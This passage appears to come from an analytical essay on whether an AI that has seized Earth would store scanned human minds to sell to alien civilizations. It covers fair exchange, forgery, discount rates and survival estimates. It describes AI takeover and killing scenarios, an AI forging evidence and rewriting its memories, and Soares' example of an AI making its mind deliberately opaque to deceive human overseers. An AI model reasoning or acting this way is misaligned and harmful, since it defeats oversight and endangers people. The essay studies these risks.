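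The buyer also has no practical way to measure depth. Bennett shows that proving a particular object deep can take exponential work, and that nobody can prove an object shallow. Even a perfect measurement would leave some doubt, because any string can be produced in many ways. Bennett (2018) returned to true and false evidence in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, with the puzzle of the Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by pure chance with memories of a past that never happened.

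Finally, something can be hard to fake without being worth buying. The web essay *Measuring Complexity* points out that the last California condor would be far harder to replace than the billionth cow, but that the cow is more useful to anyone who wants a meal or a jacket.

### Evidence the AI cannot change

The AI could support its claims with objects from Earth. Bennett once remarked that a beer can pull-tab he found outside a hotel made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that had produced the beer. A rubbish tip would be excellent evidence that somebody had lived on Earth. The buyer could date rocks and bones by radioactive decay and compare the tip with what the stored minds remember throwing away. But an AI that can rearrange atoms could presumably forge a rubbish tip.

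The AI cannot change light that has already left Earth. In the earlier example of civilizations that start 490 million light years apart, light from the living Earth reaches the buyer's frontier after about 330 million years, long before the AI does. By then the light is so faint that a mirror with roughly the surface area of the Earth would collect about one photon of reflected sunlight per second. This might eventually show that the planet had oxygen and life, but the buyer would need a telescope about 165 light years wide to make out details a metre across.

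Radio broadcasts would be far more useful because they contain names, voices and dates. Under ideal conditions, a dish about 60 million kilometres across could pick up one bit per second from a one-megawatt transmitter at that distance. Following someone's speech, at 10,000 bits per second, would require a dish about two thirds as wide as Neptune's orbit.

A civilization that owns galaxies could build such a dish, but it would have to point it at the sun before it knew that anyone had lived there. News of the sale leaves Earth after the broadcasts and travels no faster, so the broadcasts have already passed the buyer when the news arrives. The buyer can therefore use them only if it happened to record that part of the sky for some other reason. The AI may also have its own archive of the broadcasts and make its forgeries match them.

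A cryptographic commitment is more practical. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, called a fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. The AI takes the fingerprint of every scan, then the fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until only one is left. It broadcasts that fingerprint to the surrounding galaxies. Hundreds of millions of years later, it can prove that any one of eight billion files was in the original collection by supplying about 33 other fingerprints, roughly a kilobyte of data at today's usual fingerprint length.

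A matching fingerprint proves that the AI has not changed the files since the broadcast, but not that they were genuine at the time. It is much stronger evidence that they were genuine when combined with Bennett's slow growth law, because a young AI has had little time to compute anything. If the buyer can tell that the fingerprint left Earth within a year of the takeover, the AI had at most about a year, and only one planet's computers, to forge eight billion people whose memories agree, and scanning real people might well have been easier.

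The buyer or someone it trusts must have received the original broadcast, because the AI could make up a date later. The AI can help by sending the fingerprint in a powerful beam, which would be much easier to detect than television signals. The fingerprint should also be long. Finding two collections with the same 256-bit fingerprint takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is probably feasible for an AI that controls a star. With 1,024 bits, it would take about 2⁵¹² attempts, more than all the energy in the reachable universe could power. This assumes that the hash function has no hidden weakness, which nobody has yet proved for any function in use.

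An AI that prepares this way could probably satisfy a careful buyer, but even a very honest AI will have a much harder time if it doesn't think about evidence until it meets the buyer.

### Reading the AI's mind

The buyer might instead examine the AI and look for its memory of making the scans. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that AIs could inspect each other's minds, but Soares explained in the 2022 essay why an AI might make itself hard to understand. He imagined people who have a paperclip maximizer locked in a box and will release it only if it would later give them half the universe. The AI has a reason to let them understand it, but a stronger reason to make them wrongly think they do, because it could then keep everything.

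Soares suggested that an AI could deceive humans without losing its ability to trade with aliens. It could add a few parts to its mind that humans would find obscure but a superintelligence could read. In his example, these parts make the AI cooperate only with those who can tell from its code that its password is "potato". Humans would release the AI because its mind looks mostly trustworthy, and would then lose everything. Aliens could read the password, so they would get an honest trading partner.

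Soares considered two reasons aliens might refuse to deal with such an AI. They could object on principle to the way it had treated humans, but he doubted that many would, or that trade with all those who did would be worth half a universe to the AI. Or the extra parts could make the AI too complicated for some of them to understand. More obscurity helps an AI exploit naive species but deters partners who have trouble following it, and Soares did not know how much would be best. He would be "rather shocked" if the amount needed to fool humans put off alien superintelligences.

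This suggests that a buyer at least as capable as the AI could check its account of the scans. A less capable buyer would be in much the same position as the humans with the box. Even a capable buyer would be examining a mind that could have been rewriting itself for hundreds of millions of years. An AI could forge the files, replace its memory of doing so with a memory of scanning people, and then answer every question sincerely. To detect this from the AI's mind, the buyer would have to find traces of the replacement.

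### Why information is hard to sell

Even if the files are genuine and the AI can prove it, the AI still faces a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until it has seen the information, and by then it has no need to pay. To examine a stored mind thoroughly, the buyer needs the whole file.

The problem is less serious for a large collection than for a single invention. The AI can let the buyer choose a thousand files at random and keep them for free. If 1% of the collection is defective, the chance that none of the thousand files is defective is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The AI gives away only about one file in eight million. This works well for a buyer who wants to rescue everyone, but the free samples may be enough for a buyer who only wants to study humans.

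In 1970 another economist, George Akerlof, showed how a market can collapse when sellers know more than buyers. People shopping for used cars can't tell good ones from bad ones, which Americans call lemons, so they offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep them. That lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers offer less, and the cycle repeats until perhaps only lemons are left.

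An AI with genuine scans would not withdraw them in this way, because it has no other use for them and has already paid to make them. The damage happens much earlier, when the AI decides whether to scan anyone. Let *P* be the chance that it meets a willing buyer, *B* the payment and *C* the full cost of making and keeping the records. Let *q* be the chance that forgeries would pass the buyer's checks, and *F* the cost of forging them once a buyer has appeared. If real scans always pass, and forging is worth its cost, then scanning is better than waiting and forging only when

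*P* × ((1 − *q*) × *B* + *F*) > *C*.

If forgeries take few resources to make and almost always pass, an AI gains little by scanning real people instead, unless the payment is enormous. If they take none and pass 99% of the time, the AI should spend at most a hundredth of what it could spend on scanning if they never passed. Careful checking by buyers would therefore help give an AI a reason to scan people, but the AI has to foresee that checking as well as the demand.

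The first buyer can also copy the files and sell them for little more than the energy needed to transmit them, and competition between it and the AI will push the price down toward that level. If the first buyer is kind, other civilizations have much less reason to pay, because the people are already safe. Each compassionate civilization might therefore wait for another to rescue them. Distance partly protects the AI, which can sell to neighbors on opposite sides of its territory before either hears what the other has bought, because their messages may take hundreds of millions of years to arrive.

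### Whether the seller can delete its copies

A caring buyer would usually want the AI to delete its remaining copies after the sale, so that nobody else could buy the same people for experiments or hold them hostage. The buyer might let the AI keep those copies until it had safely stored its own in several places. Some buyers might see each copy as a person with a claim to be run, and ask the AI to hand over duplicates instead of erasing them.

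The AI can show the buyer an empty memory store, but it cannot prove that it has no others. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, makes the same point about digital goods, where a seller cannot stop a customer who returns a file from keeping a copy. Cryptographers have ways to prove that a device has erased its memory, for instance by filling it with random data and asking for the data back. But the buyer must know how much memory the device has, and could not know this about an AI that controls galaxies. In some quantum schemes, someone who holds an encrypted message can prove that they destroyed it before receiving the key. These schemes do not help either, because the AI made the scans itself and could have copied them at any time.

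The buyer could instead give the AI a reason not to use any copies it has kept, for example by spreading the payment over a billion years and ceasing to pay if a copy turned up elsewhere. This would discourage open resale, but not a secret sale to someone far away.

### Exchanging the files for the payment

Neither side wants to go first. If the AI sends the files first, the buyer may keep its stars, and if the buyer gives up the stars first, the AI may keep the files or sell them to somebody else. Computer scientists call this the problem of fair exchange. Pagnia and colleagues set three requirements for a solution. If both sides are honest, each must get what it wanted. An honest side must not be left waiting forever. If one side cheats, the honest side must not lose anything valuable.

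A simultaneous exchange would solve the problem, but sending a file takes time, and either side can stop partway through. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible without an identified party that everyone trusts beforehand. Their proof covers networks where messages arrive within a known time, so knowing the speed of light would not help the two civilizations.

A trusted third party, or trustee, would make the exchange simple by collecting both sides' goods, checking them and passing them on. The third AI that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine both sides building together would be such a trustee, if the two civilizations could agree on a design. The trustee can check the files, encrypt them and keep only the key, so it doesn't need to store eight billion minds. If it accepts a key without checking the files, it cannot guarantee that the key will decrypt anything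 useful, though it may later be able to prove who cheated.

In some schemes the trustee steps in only if there is a dispute. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in these schemes, a party who hopes to avoid involving the trustee gives the other side an advantage. Weaker forms of fairness let the victim go to court afterwards, but no court has authority over two galactic civilizations.

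Without a trustee, the AI and the buyer could still trade in small instalments. Suppose the price is the matter of ten stars and they divide the sale into a thousand parts. In each round, the AI sends eight million minds and in return the buyer hands over about as much matter as ten Jupiters. A side that cheats gains only one instalment. If they are ten light years apart, a thousand rounds take 20,000 years, which is short compared with a wait of 500 million years. The last instalment remains a problem because neither side has future instalments to lose. If both expect cheating at the end, they also have less reason to be honest in the round before, and so on back to the first. They may still complete the sale if they expect to trade in other things afterwards.

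Instalments suit a buyer that wants to rescue the stored people, because it values the last million as much as the first. A buyer that wants to study them would learn most from the early files and might then stop paying, so the AI should charge it more at the beginning.

Zero-knowledge proofs, known since the 1980s, could reduce the amount of trust needed. They let someone prove that a secret has a certain property without revealing anything else about it. The AI could send the files encrypted and prove that they pass the buyer's test and that a particular key will open them. The buyer would then be paying for a short key whose worth it already knew. On Earth, people have used such proofs to sell secrets for digital money, through a payment system that releases the money only when the seller reveals the key. That system acts as the trustee, and interstellar trade has no equivalent.

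The proof shows only that the files pass the test, so it is of little use if the test is easy to cheat. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a text on some subject and checks only that it contains certain keywords. A seller who knows this can string the words together at random. The buyer should therefore choose its questions after the AI has committed to the files. The AI also has to make sure that the test does not secretly send the files to the buyer and then report a failure. It could run the test in a sealed environment and release only a yes or no for each person. That would reveal eight billion bits, or one gigabyte, far too little to reconstruct anyone. But if the test involves waking people up and questioning them, the AI would run the test, and the buyer could not see how the AI treated them.

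Stars at the border are a better payment than paperclips made by the buyer, because the AI can occupy the stars and make the paperclips itself. If the buyer made them a hundred light years away, the AI would see them a hundred years late and would have to work out whether they were solid or just a shiny surface around a habitable planet. The buyer could also melt them down once it had the files.

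### Taking the files by force

A buyer much stronger than the AI might take the files without paying, but files are easier to protect than stars. The AI can encrypt each file with a random key of the same length, which makes the result indistinguishable from random noise, and store the key far from the encrypted file. An invader who captures only one of them can't recover the original, and the AI can make that permanent by destroying the other. Bennett uses the same construction to show that two shallow strings can be deep when put together.

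An invader could still capture both parts, or capture the AI and read the locations from its memory. The invader might also bribe or deceive some distant part of the AI that had drifted from the original goals. One leak would be enough, because whoever received the files could copy them. The AI can reduce this risk by splitting the key among many sites, but it then has to keep all the pieces intact until it finds a buyer.

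If the AI is losing a war, the files may be one of the few things it can still bargain with. A compassionate invader might leave the AI a few stars in exchange for the key, since more fighting could destroy the people the invader wants to save. But if the AI threatens to destroy them only to get those stars, it is demanding a ransom, and an invader known to give in could expect the same threat from the next AI it attacked.

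## What the AI would keep, and whether it would pay

The AI has to decide what to preserve during its takeover, long before it knows who might buy. It could keep records of human culture and genes, stored minds, running minds or living people. These would satisfy different buyers, and keeping some of them would slow the AI down far more than keeping others.

| | Main cost to the AI | Buyer who would pay more for it |
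|---|---|---|
| Cultural and genetic records | Almost nothing, since most of the data is already digital | A scholar who wants to know how humans lived and evolved |
| Stored minds | Collecting and preserving the brains | A rescuer who accepts that a copy is the person |
| Running minds | The same, plus computers and energy for as long as they run | Someone who wants the people to have good lives in the meantime, or wants a working society to study |
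| Living people | Slower industrial growth, shelter, and the risk of resistance | A rescuer who thinks that people survive only if their bodies do |

Records are so easy to store that an AI would need hardly any reason to keep them. *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (Hippke, Leyland and Learned, 2017) describes a data tape made of a long chain of carbon atoms, with the data encoded in the small chemical groups on each atom, and assumes that it stores 10²³ bits per gram. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the world's entire digital storage at about 1.6 × 10²² bytes, which would weigh little more than a gram at that density. The genomes of eight billion people would add about a milligram, if each takes the 1.2 × 10¹⁰ bits estimated in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (Hippke, 2019).

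A buyer who only wanted to learn about humanity might be content with people rebuilt from records, but one who wanted to rescue people would not, because anyone rebuilt this way would have made-up memories wherever the records had gaps.

### The weight of eight billion minds

Neuroscientists have mapped only tiny pieces of the human brain in the detail a stored mind would probably require. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024) imaged a cubic millimetre of tissue that surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. The sample contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the connections between neurons. The data took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

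A whole brain is more than a million times larger. The amount of data depends on the size of the voxels, the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image. With voxels 10 nanometres across and two bytes for each, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes per brain, so all the digital storage in the world could hold six to eight brains. With 25-nanometre voxels, a brain takes 128 to 180 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte). *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives 206 exabytes for 18-nanometre voxels at one byte each. Hard disks to store that would cost about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices.

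Software can already compress such images 128-fold without making it harder to trace the neurons. The AI could save far more by discarding the images and keeping only the strength of each connection. Hippke puts this at 7 × 10¹⁴ bits per brain and rounds it up to 10¹⁵. For the whole human population, the carbon tape would then weigh as follows:

| What the AI keeps | Data per person | Weight for eight billion people |
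|---|---|---|
| Connection strengths only | 0.1 petabytes | 80 grams |
| Compressed images, 25-nanometre voxels | 1 to 1.4 exabytes | 640 to 900 kilograms |
| Compressed images, 10-nanometre voxels | 16 to 22 exabytes | 10 to 14 tonnes |
| Raw images, 10-nanometre voxels | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes | 1,300 to 1,800 tonnes |

These weights may be ten to fifty times too low. The atomic masses that Hippke and colleagues give for the most stable version of their tape work out to only about 10²² bits per gram, before any casing or error correction. Even so, the raw images of everyone alive would fit on one large ship.

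The AI might well keep the raw images. Zanichelli and colleagues say that which biological details a faithful copy needs is still an unsolved question. Electron microscopes capture the shape of neurons but little of their chemistry, and imaging 30 kinds of molecule would multiply the data by 30. Nobody can yet reliably predict a neuron's behavior from its structure, so the AI might also want recordings of living brains. It has only one chance to collect all this, and it can spare the storage for details that turn out not to matter.

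Keeping the data readable for hundreds of millions of years seems feasible. *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (2013) proposes a medium intended to last between a million and a billion years. By Hippke and colleagues' figures, cosmic rays displace fewer than 10¹¹ of the roughly 10²³ atoms in an unshielded cubic centimetre each year. Over 500 million years that is less than one atom in 2,000, which error correction could probably handle. The AI could also bury the store under several metres of rock or recopy it occasionally. Delivery would be slower by radio than by ship, since even the smallest files in the table would take about 250 million years to send at a gigabit per second.

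Running the minds takes much more than storing them. The web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli and colleagues) estimates that simulating one human brain requires 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ calculations per second. An AI with no interest in people would have no reason to run the minds unless it expected a buyer to pay extra.

### Why most of the cost comes early

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that keeping people physically alive would probably take well under a billionth of an AI's long-run resources, and keeping them only as uploads perhaps a trillionth. Nearly all of this loss comes from delay, because the later the AI leaves Earth, the more galaxies at the far edge of its reach it loses. An AI that will own billions of galaxies can easily feed people, and Greenblatt estimated that eventually giving them a whole star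 would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the total.

The reachable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Its volume therefore shrinks each year by three parts in 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the AI is delayed by a month, it loses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could have reached. If it is delayed by two days, it loses about a trillionth.

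An AI with neighbors loses a larger share of its territory by delaying. In the earlier example with one expanding civilization per million galaxies, the AI's territory ends about 245 million light years from Earth, where it meets its neighbors' territory. If everyone expands at half the speed of light, leaving a year late moves that frontier a quarter of a light year closer to Earth. The AI then loses about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of its territory, and a delay of only three hours is enough to lose a trillionth. Nearby neighbors make a sale more likely, but they also increase the share of territory the AI loses if it delays to prepare for one.

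The AI may not be able to scan anyone at this stage. Twenty of today's fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so a single microscope would need about 190,000 years to image one, and imaging everyone within a year would take more than 10¹⁵ microscopes. The AI would have to invent a much faster method while it was taking over the world.

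The AI could avoid this problem by preserving the brains first and scanning them later. Laboratories already pump chemicals through an animal's brain as it dies, which preserves the structure until someone can slice and image it. All the brains in the world weigh about 11 million tonnes and would fit in a cube roughly 210 metres across. Waiting also reduces the share of the AI's industry that scanning would take. If that industry doubles every month, devoting a thousandth of it to scanning sets growth back by about an hour. Ten months later, the same job takes only a millionth of it and sets growth back by about four seconds.

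An AI that keeps people alive has to shelter them while it expands. Greenblatt suggested that it could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, slow down as needed while it moved everyone into them, and then carry on. He expected this to take less than a year and probably less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact would delay the AI by less than three years and probably less than one. An AI that kills people and preserves their brains doesn't need the shelters, doesn't have to guard against resistance, and can use deadlier methods during the takeover. But it has to choose a weapon that leaves brains intact, and its robots have to reach the bodies within hours, before the tissue decays.

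It is uncertain how much an AI would save by killing people and preserving their brains instead of sheltering them. One commenter expected the difference between the two to be much more than the thousandfold gap in Greenblatt's estimates. Greenblatt replied that the AI would have to spend time rounding people up in either case, so the delays might be comparable. The gap is large only if preserving a brain is much quicker than housing a person.

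### Buyers who want living people

Buyers who value physical continuity would pay nothing for a stored mind. If enough of them exist and they offer enough, an AI would gain more by keeping people alive than by storing their minds.

The same commenter thought that an AI would prefer the files to a living population, because it has to choose before it knows which buyers exist and can sell files to more kinds of buyer. It could build new bodies, or even a replica of the solar system, for a buyer who wanted them. It would lose only the buyers who insist that the originals had lived on without a break, a demand the commenter found oddly specific. Other buyers might prefer a copy made at the takeover to a population that had spent millions of years in poor conditions.

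Greenblatt disagreed about how odd this is. He expected that most buyers would pay for humans out of respect for human wishes, and many humans regard uploading without consent as a kind of death. Such a buyer would ask for living people because the people themselves would have asked for it. Greenblatt thought that keeping them alive wouldn't take many more resources than scanning them.

The long wait weakens his case if the buyer is a neighbor the AI has yet to meet. Five hundred million years is about 20 million human generations, and our species is about 300,000 years old. Unless the AI stopped people from ageing, it would offer the buyer remote and possibly unrecognizable descendants of the people it spared.

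The extra payment would also have to be large. Suppose that sparing people delays the AI by a month more than preserving their brains would, that this delay loses it 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of its resources, and that it has a one in a thousand chance of completing a sale to a buyer who insists on living bodies. Such a buyer would have to offer more than the AI could get for files, by at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the AI's resources. An AI could hedge by storing everyone and keeping a few thousand people alive, which would satisfy some of these buyers but leave nearly everybody dead.

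### When the sale is worth preparing for

The condition given at the start for keeping stored minds left out the wait. If the AI values a payment less for each year it has to wait, at a yearly discount rate *δ*, then a payment after *T* years is worth only *e*^(−*δT*) times as much to it as the same payment today. The full condition is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *B* × *e*^(−*δT*) > *C*,

where *p*₁ is the chance of contact, *p*₂ the chance of a willing buyer, *p*₃ the chance that the exchange succeeds, *B* the price and *C* the cost.

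Suppose preserving everyone costs a trillionth of the AI's resources (10⁻¹²) and a buyer would pay a billionth (10⁻⁹). Without discounting, preservation is worthwhile if the product of the three probabilities is more than one in a thousand. If the product is one in a hundred, the expected payment is ten times the cost, so preservation is still worthwhile if the wait reduces the payment's value by less than a factor of ten. For a wait of 500 million years, *δ* must therefore be below ln(10) / 500 million, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

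Changing one input at a time gives the following:

| Change to the example | Expected payment divided by cost, before discounting | Highest yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Chance of a sale one in ten | 100 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Chance of a sale one in ten thousand | 0.1 | Never worthwhile |
| Price a thousand times higher | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Price a thousand times lower | 0.01 | Never worthwhile |
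| Cost a thousand times lower | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Wait of 50 million years | 10 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Wait of 2 billion years | 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The AI's patience matters most, because the value of a payment falls exponentially with the wait. A price a thousand times higher lets the AI be only four times as impatient. An AI that discounts the future by one part in a million per year is far more patient than any human institution, but it would still need a payment 10²¹⁷ times as large to make up for a wait of 500 million years. At 1% per year, the multiple has more than two million digits. No buyer can pay that much, so the AI has to be almost perfectly patient.

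Even an AI that doesn't mind waiting has to account for the chance that the trade never happens. It might lose the files, be defeated in a war, or change its goals so much that it no longer wants what the buyer offers. A yearly risk of one in a hundred million has the same effect as an annual discount rate of 10⁻⁸, which is too high for the trade to be worthwhile in the original example. Storing copies around many stars protects the files, but the AI also has to preserve its own goals.

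For a patient AI, the price is the most uncertain input. An AI with a million galaxies has about 10¹⁷ stars, as many as the kind civilization in the earlier example. That civilization spent a billionth of its stars, or 100 million, on rescuing a thousand destroyed species, so it could spend only 100,000 on each, or 10⁻¹² of the AI's resources. With a one in a hundred chance of a sale, the AI could justify spending only 10⁻¹⁴ of its resources. If there is one expanding civilization per million galaxies, the AI would lose that much from a delay of less than two minutes. It could sell copies to several neighbors, but to profit it would probably still have to preserve the brains with a very small part of its industry and scan them later.

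The weight of the files hardly affects the calculation, and the chance of contact matters much less than the chance that anyone would pay. Raising the chance of contact from one half to certainty only doubles the expected payment, while the chance that anyone would pay could easily be a thousand times lower than an optimist supposes.

### Why slight caring may not be enough

The comparison with peaches and apples, given earlier as a reason a buyer might never rescue anyone, was originally an objection to Greenblatt's hopes about the AI itself. An AI that cares slightly about humans won't necessarily devote a small share of its resources to them. A billionth of the reachable galaxies is still about 20 galaxies or more, and the AI may use all of them for something it prefers. Another commenter estimated that the eight tonnes of matter needed to keep one person in minimal comfort could instead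 perform nearly 10³⁹ calculations per second.

According to the comparison, a weak preference can also get lost in a long plan. An AI asked to choose between a preserved Earth and a galaxy of something else might occasionally choose the Earth, but if carrying out that choice takes many steps, it has many chances to change its mind. For example, if it has a 90% chance of sticking to the plan at each of 50 steps, it finishes only about one time in 200.

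Greenblatt granted that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep humans alive for their own sake. But such an AI could still sell them. If a paperclip maximizer gave up a trillionth of its paperclips to store human minds and expected to gain ten trillionths by trading them, it would expect to end up with more paperclips. This holds even if it doesn't care about people, want variety or value each extra paperclip less than the last.

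Offering the AI something it values only partly answers the objection, because a buyer must still want humans enough to give something up for them, and the objection applies in full to that buyer. The AI also has to want something that a buyer can supply. If its goal were to keep a number in its own memory as high as possible, it might need very few stars, and extra ones would be worth little to it. The problem of long plans is less serious for a seller, since nearly all the resources are needed at the beginning. Once the AI has the files, storing them takes so few resources that it has no reason to change its mind.

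### How the AI might still fail to do it

Greenblatt worried that an impatient AI might consider a month's delay worse than losing a millionth of its resources, which would require a discount rate of about 0.001% per year. An AI with a tenth of that rate could easily spare living people if it cared about them slightly, but it would still see no value in a payment 500 million years away. An AI therefore needs much more patience to keep files for sale than to spare people out of kindness. Greenblatt also noted that impatient AIs have less reason to take over and more reason to accept deals from humans, so those that do take over may be more patient than average. But an AI can be patient enough to plan a takeover over several years without caring what happens hundreds of millions of years later.

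Rivalry would increase the AI's loss from collecting brains far more than distance does. Two equally matched AIs might each double their industry every month, with their final shares of the universe depending on how much industry they have when the race ends. If one of them paused for a day to collect brains, it would end up with about 49.4% instead of 50%, losing more than 1% of what it would have had. An AI without rivals would lose less than a hundred-billionth of what it would have had by the same pause, even with alien neighbors. The two AIs could agree to pause together or share the work, but each would have to trust the other not to use the time to get ahead.

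An AI might also overlook the opportunity. In the example, it expects to gain about ten trillionths of its resources, and it has to act during the busiest weeks of its existence, when thousands of other decisions probably matter more. It may not yet have thought much about aliens. Greenblatt noted that an AI directing a huge industrial expansion may handle minor tasks better than human organizations do. But a mistake would be permanent, because the AI can't recover brains it has destroyed.

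Finally, the AI might keep only a sample. Raw images of ten thousand people would weigh about two kilograms, and a few robots could collect that many brains from a single town. If most buyers are scholars or collectors, the sample would earn nearly the full price. The AI would preserve everyone else only if it expected to meet a rescuer who paid for each person. At a price of 100 million stars for eight billion people, each person is worth about an eightieth of a star, and a one in a hundred chance of a sale reduces that to one star for every 8,000 people. The AI would stop wherever collecting another brain cost more than this. It would probably begin with hospitals and large cities, and people in remote villages would be the first left out.

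## What the idea does to estimates of human survival

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the most detailed estimate of how many people would survive an AI takeover that includes alien buyers among the possible reasons for survival. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, averaged across the ways the takeover might go, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He described the notes as low-effort and set aside the possibility that we are living in a simulation.

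Most of Greenblatt's calculation concerns the risk that the growth of the AI's industry kills everyone. He thought it 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or racing a rival. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%. After allowing for AIs that care much more and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrived at a 15% chance that industrial growth kills everyone. AIs that actively want to kill people, or to do something equally bad to them, add about 4%, and extinction during the takeover itself adds at most 5%. In the cases short of extinction, about 35% of people die, which brings the expected share of people killed across all cases to about half.

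### Why there is no separate number for aliens

The 85% covers everything from slight kindness in the AI to trade with other universes. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later gave separate estimates for the AI's own concern and for trade. He thought it 35% likely that an AI would care enough by itself to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive, and 75% likely that trade would make this worthwhile, provided that the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for some other outcome. By then he had also become slightly less optimistic, raising the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to 35% and putting the chance of something like extinction at about 25%.

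If the two motives were independent, the chance that an AI has at least one of them would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%, close to the original 85%. Greenblatt agreed that they are correlated, since evidence that humans would not bother to rescue other humans would count against both. The calculation still gives a rough idea of how much his optimism depends on trade, since without it the chance that an AI has a small but sufficient motive falls from about 67% to 28%.

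It is impossible to tell how much of the 75% comes from aliens that the AI will eventually meet, because the figure also includes acausal deals, rewards from simulators and evidential cooperation. Leaving those aliens out would change nothing if more distant civilizations would pay enough by themselves, but it would remove the whole effect if no one else would pay. Greenblatt's figures are also mostly about living people, whereas an AI preparing for a sale hundreds of millions of years away has more reason to store minds as files than to keep people alive.

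One reader of Greenblatt's notes estimated a 1% chance that humans would survive because of the AI's own preferences, 1% because of deals with humans in other quantum branches, and 5–10% because of either acausal trade with aliens or being kept to trade with aliens after contact. The reader combined the last two because they are closely correlated. Another commenter, who expected an AI to prefer stored minds to living people, said they would put the chance of survival through trade below 1% if they didn't doubt the reasoning.

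The estimate that most directly addresses the sale of stored minds comes from a staff member of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a 2024 discussion. This person thought it about 50% likely that the AI would not keep any human brain-states in the long term. If it did keep them for trade, they saw less than a 1% chance that it would meet aliens willing to trade and that the sale would lead to a flourishing human civilization. Together, these figures put the chance of that outcome below half a percent. That estimate may exclude lesser forms of survival, such as a few thousand people living contentedly in an alien zoo.

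Estimates from 2023 similarly combined the motives. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50% rather than 99%, and thought the most likely reason for humanity to die was conflict between powerful AIs. Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, so the chance of extinction after a takeover was about 33%. He later lowered the 50% estimate to about 20%, and gave a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die.

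In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objected in 2026 that an AI would rarely kill only part of humanity. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few crashes involve forces that only some passengers survive. Likewise, an AI able to kill billions of people could probably kill the rest, and would have reason to, since people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back. If an AI takes over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. He groups the survival of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions with extinction, so a small population kept for sale would hardly affect his figures.

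### Whether a scan counts as death

Greenblatt counts uploading people without their consent as death, unless they would accept it on reflection. He also counts altering someone's mind so drastically that they become a very different person as death. He defines extinction as everyone dying, in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and as a result of it.

Stored minds are hard to classify under this scheme. One reader pointed out that an AI could keep its uploads paused until it met someone who wanted them, which would effectively be death because such a meeting is so unlikely. Greenblatt agreed that an upload nobody ever runs counts as death, but he expected an AI with any motive to run uploads to run some, because doing so takes very few resources. A paperclip maximizer waiting for a buyer has no such motive. Whether the people in its files had died would depend on a sale hundreds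 of millions of years later and on whether they accepted what had happened once somebody ran them, so nobody could settle the question 300 years after the takeover.

Some made-up numbers show how much the definition of survival can matter. Suppose that in 50 of 100 takeovers the AI keeps a living population, in 30 it keeps nobody in any form, and in 20 it kills everyone but stores their minds. In two of those 20, a buyer eventually gives the stored people lives they accept.

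| What counts as death | Extinctions per 100 takeovers |
|---|---|
| The death of the body | 50 |
| The death of the body, unless someone later runs the stored mind and the person accepts it | 48 |
| Only the loss of both the body and the record | 30 |

Choosing between the first two definitions changes the estimate little because sales are rare, but counting every stored mind as a survivor makes a takeover look much less deadly. Someone who expects AIs to store people often but rarely sell them can therefore report very different chances of survival depending on the definition, even though their predictions about what the AIs will do stay the same.

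Greenblatt thought counting forced uploads as death made little difference to his own estimates of human survival, because he expected some humans to stay alive in the ordinary sense in most takeovers.

In a 2025 reply to Greenblatt's notes, Soares called the sale of backups to aliens "somewhat specific and narrow" and doubted that it was more than 50% likely, which he took to be Greenblatt's view. He also expected most versions to involve a step most people would call death. He asked what the word would mean if the AI sold several copies of you, if you first woke in an alien zoo billions of years later, or if the aliens distorted your mind before restoring it.

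Greenblatt discussed the definition further with the commenter who favored files. The commenter thought an AI could reasonably conclude that people would accept uploading after a month's thought, and that it was reasonable not to call uploading death. Greenblatt was surprised that so much depended on this, but both were willing to use the word either way. They still disagreed about how much the buyers would care what humans want. The commenter suspected that powerful aliens would respect human wishes about as much as humans respect the wishes of trees, and might put people in a pleasant zoo designed partly for some other purpose.

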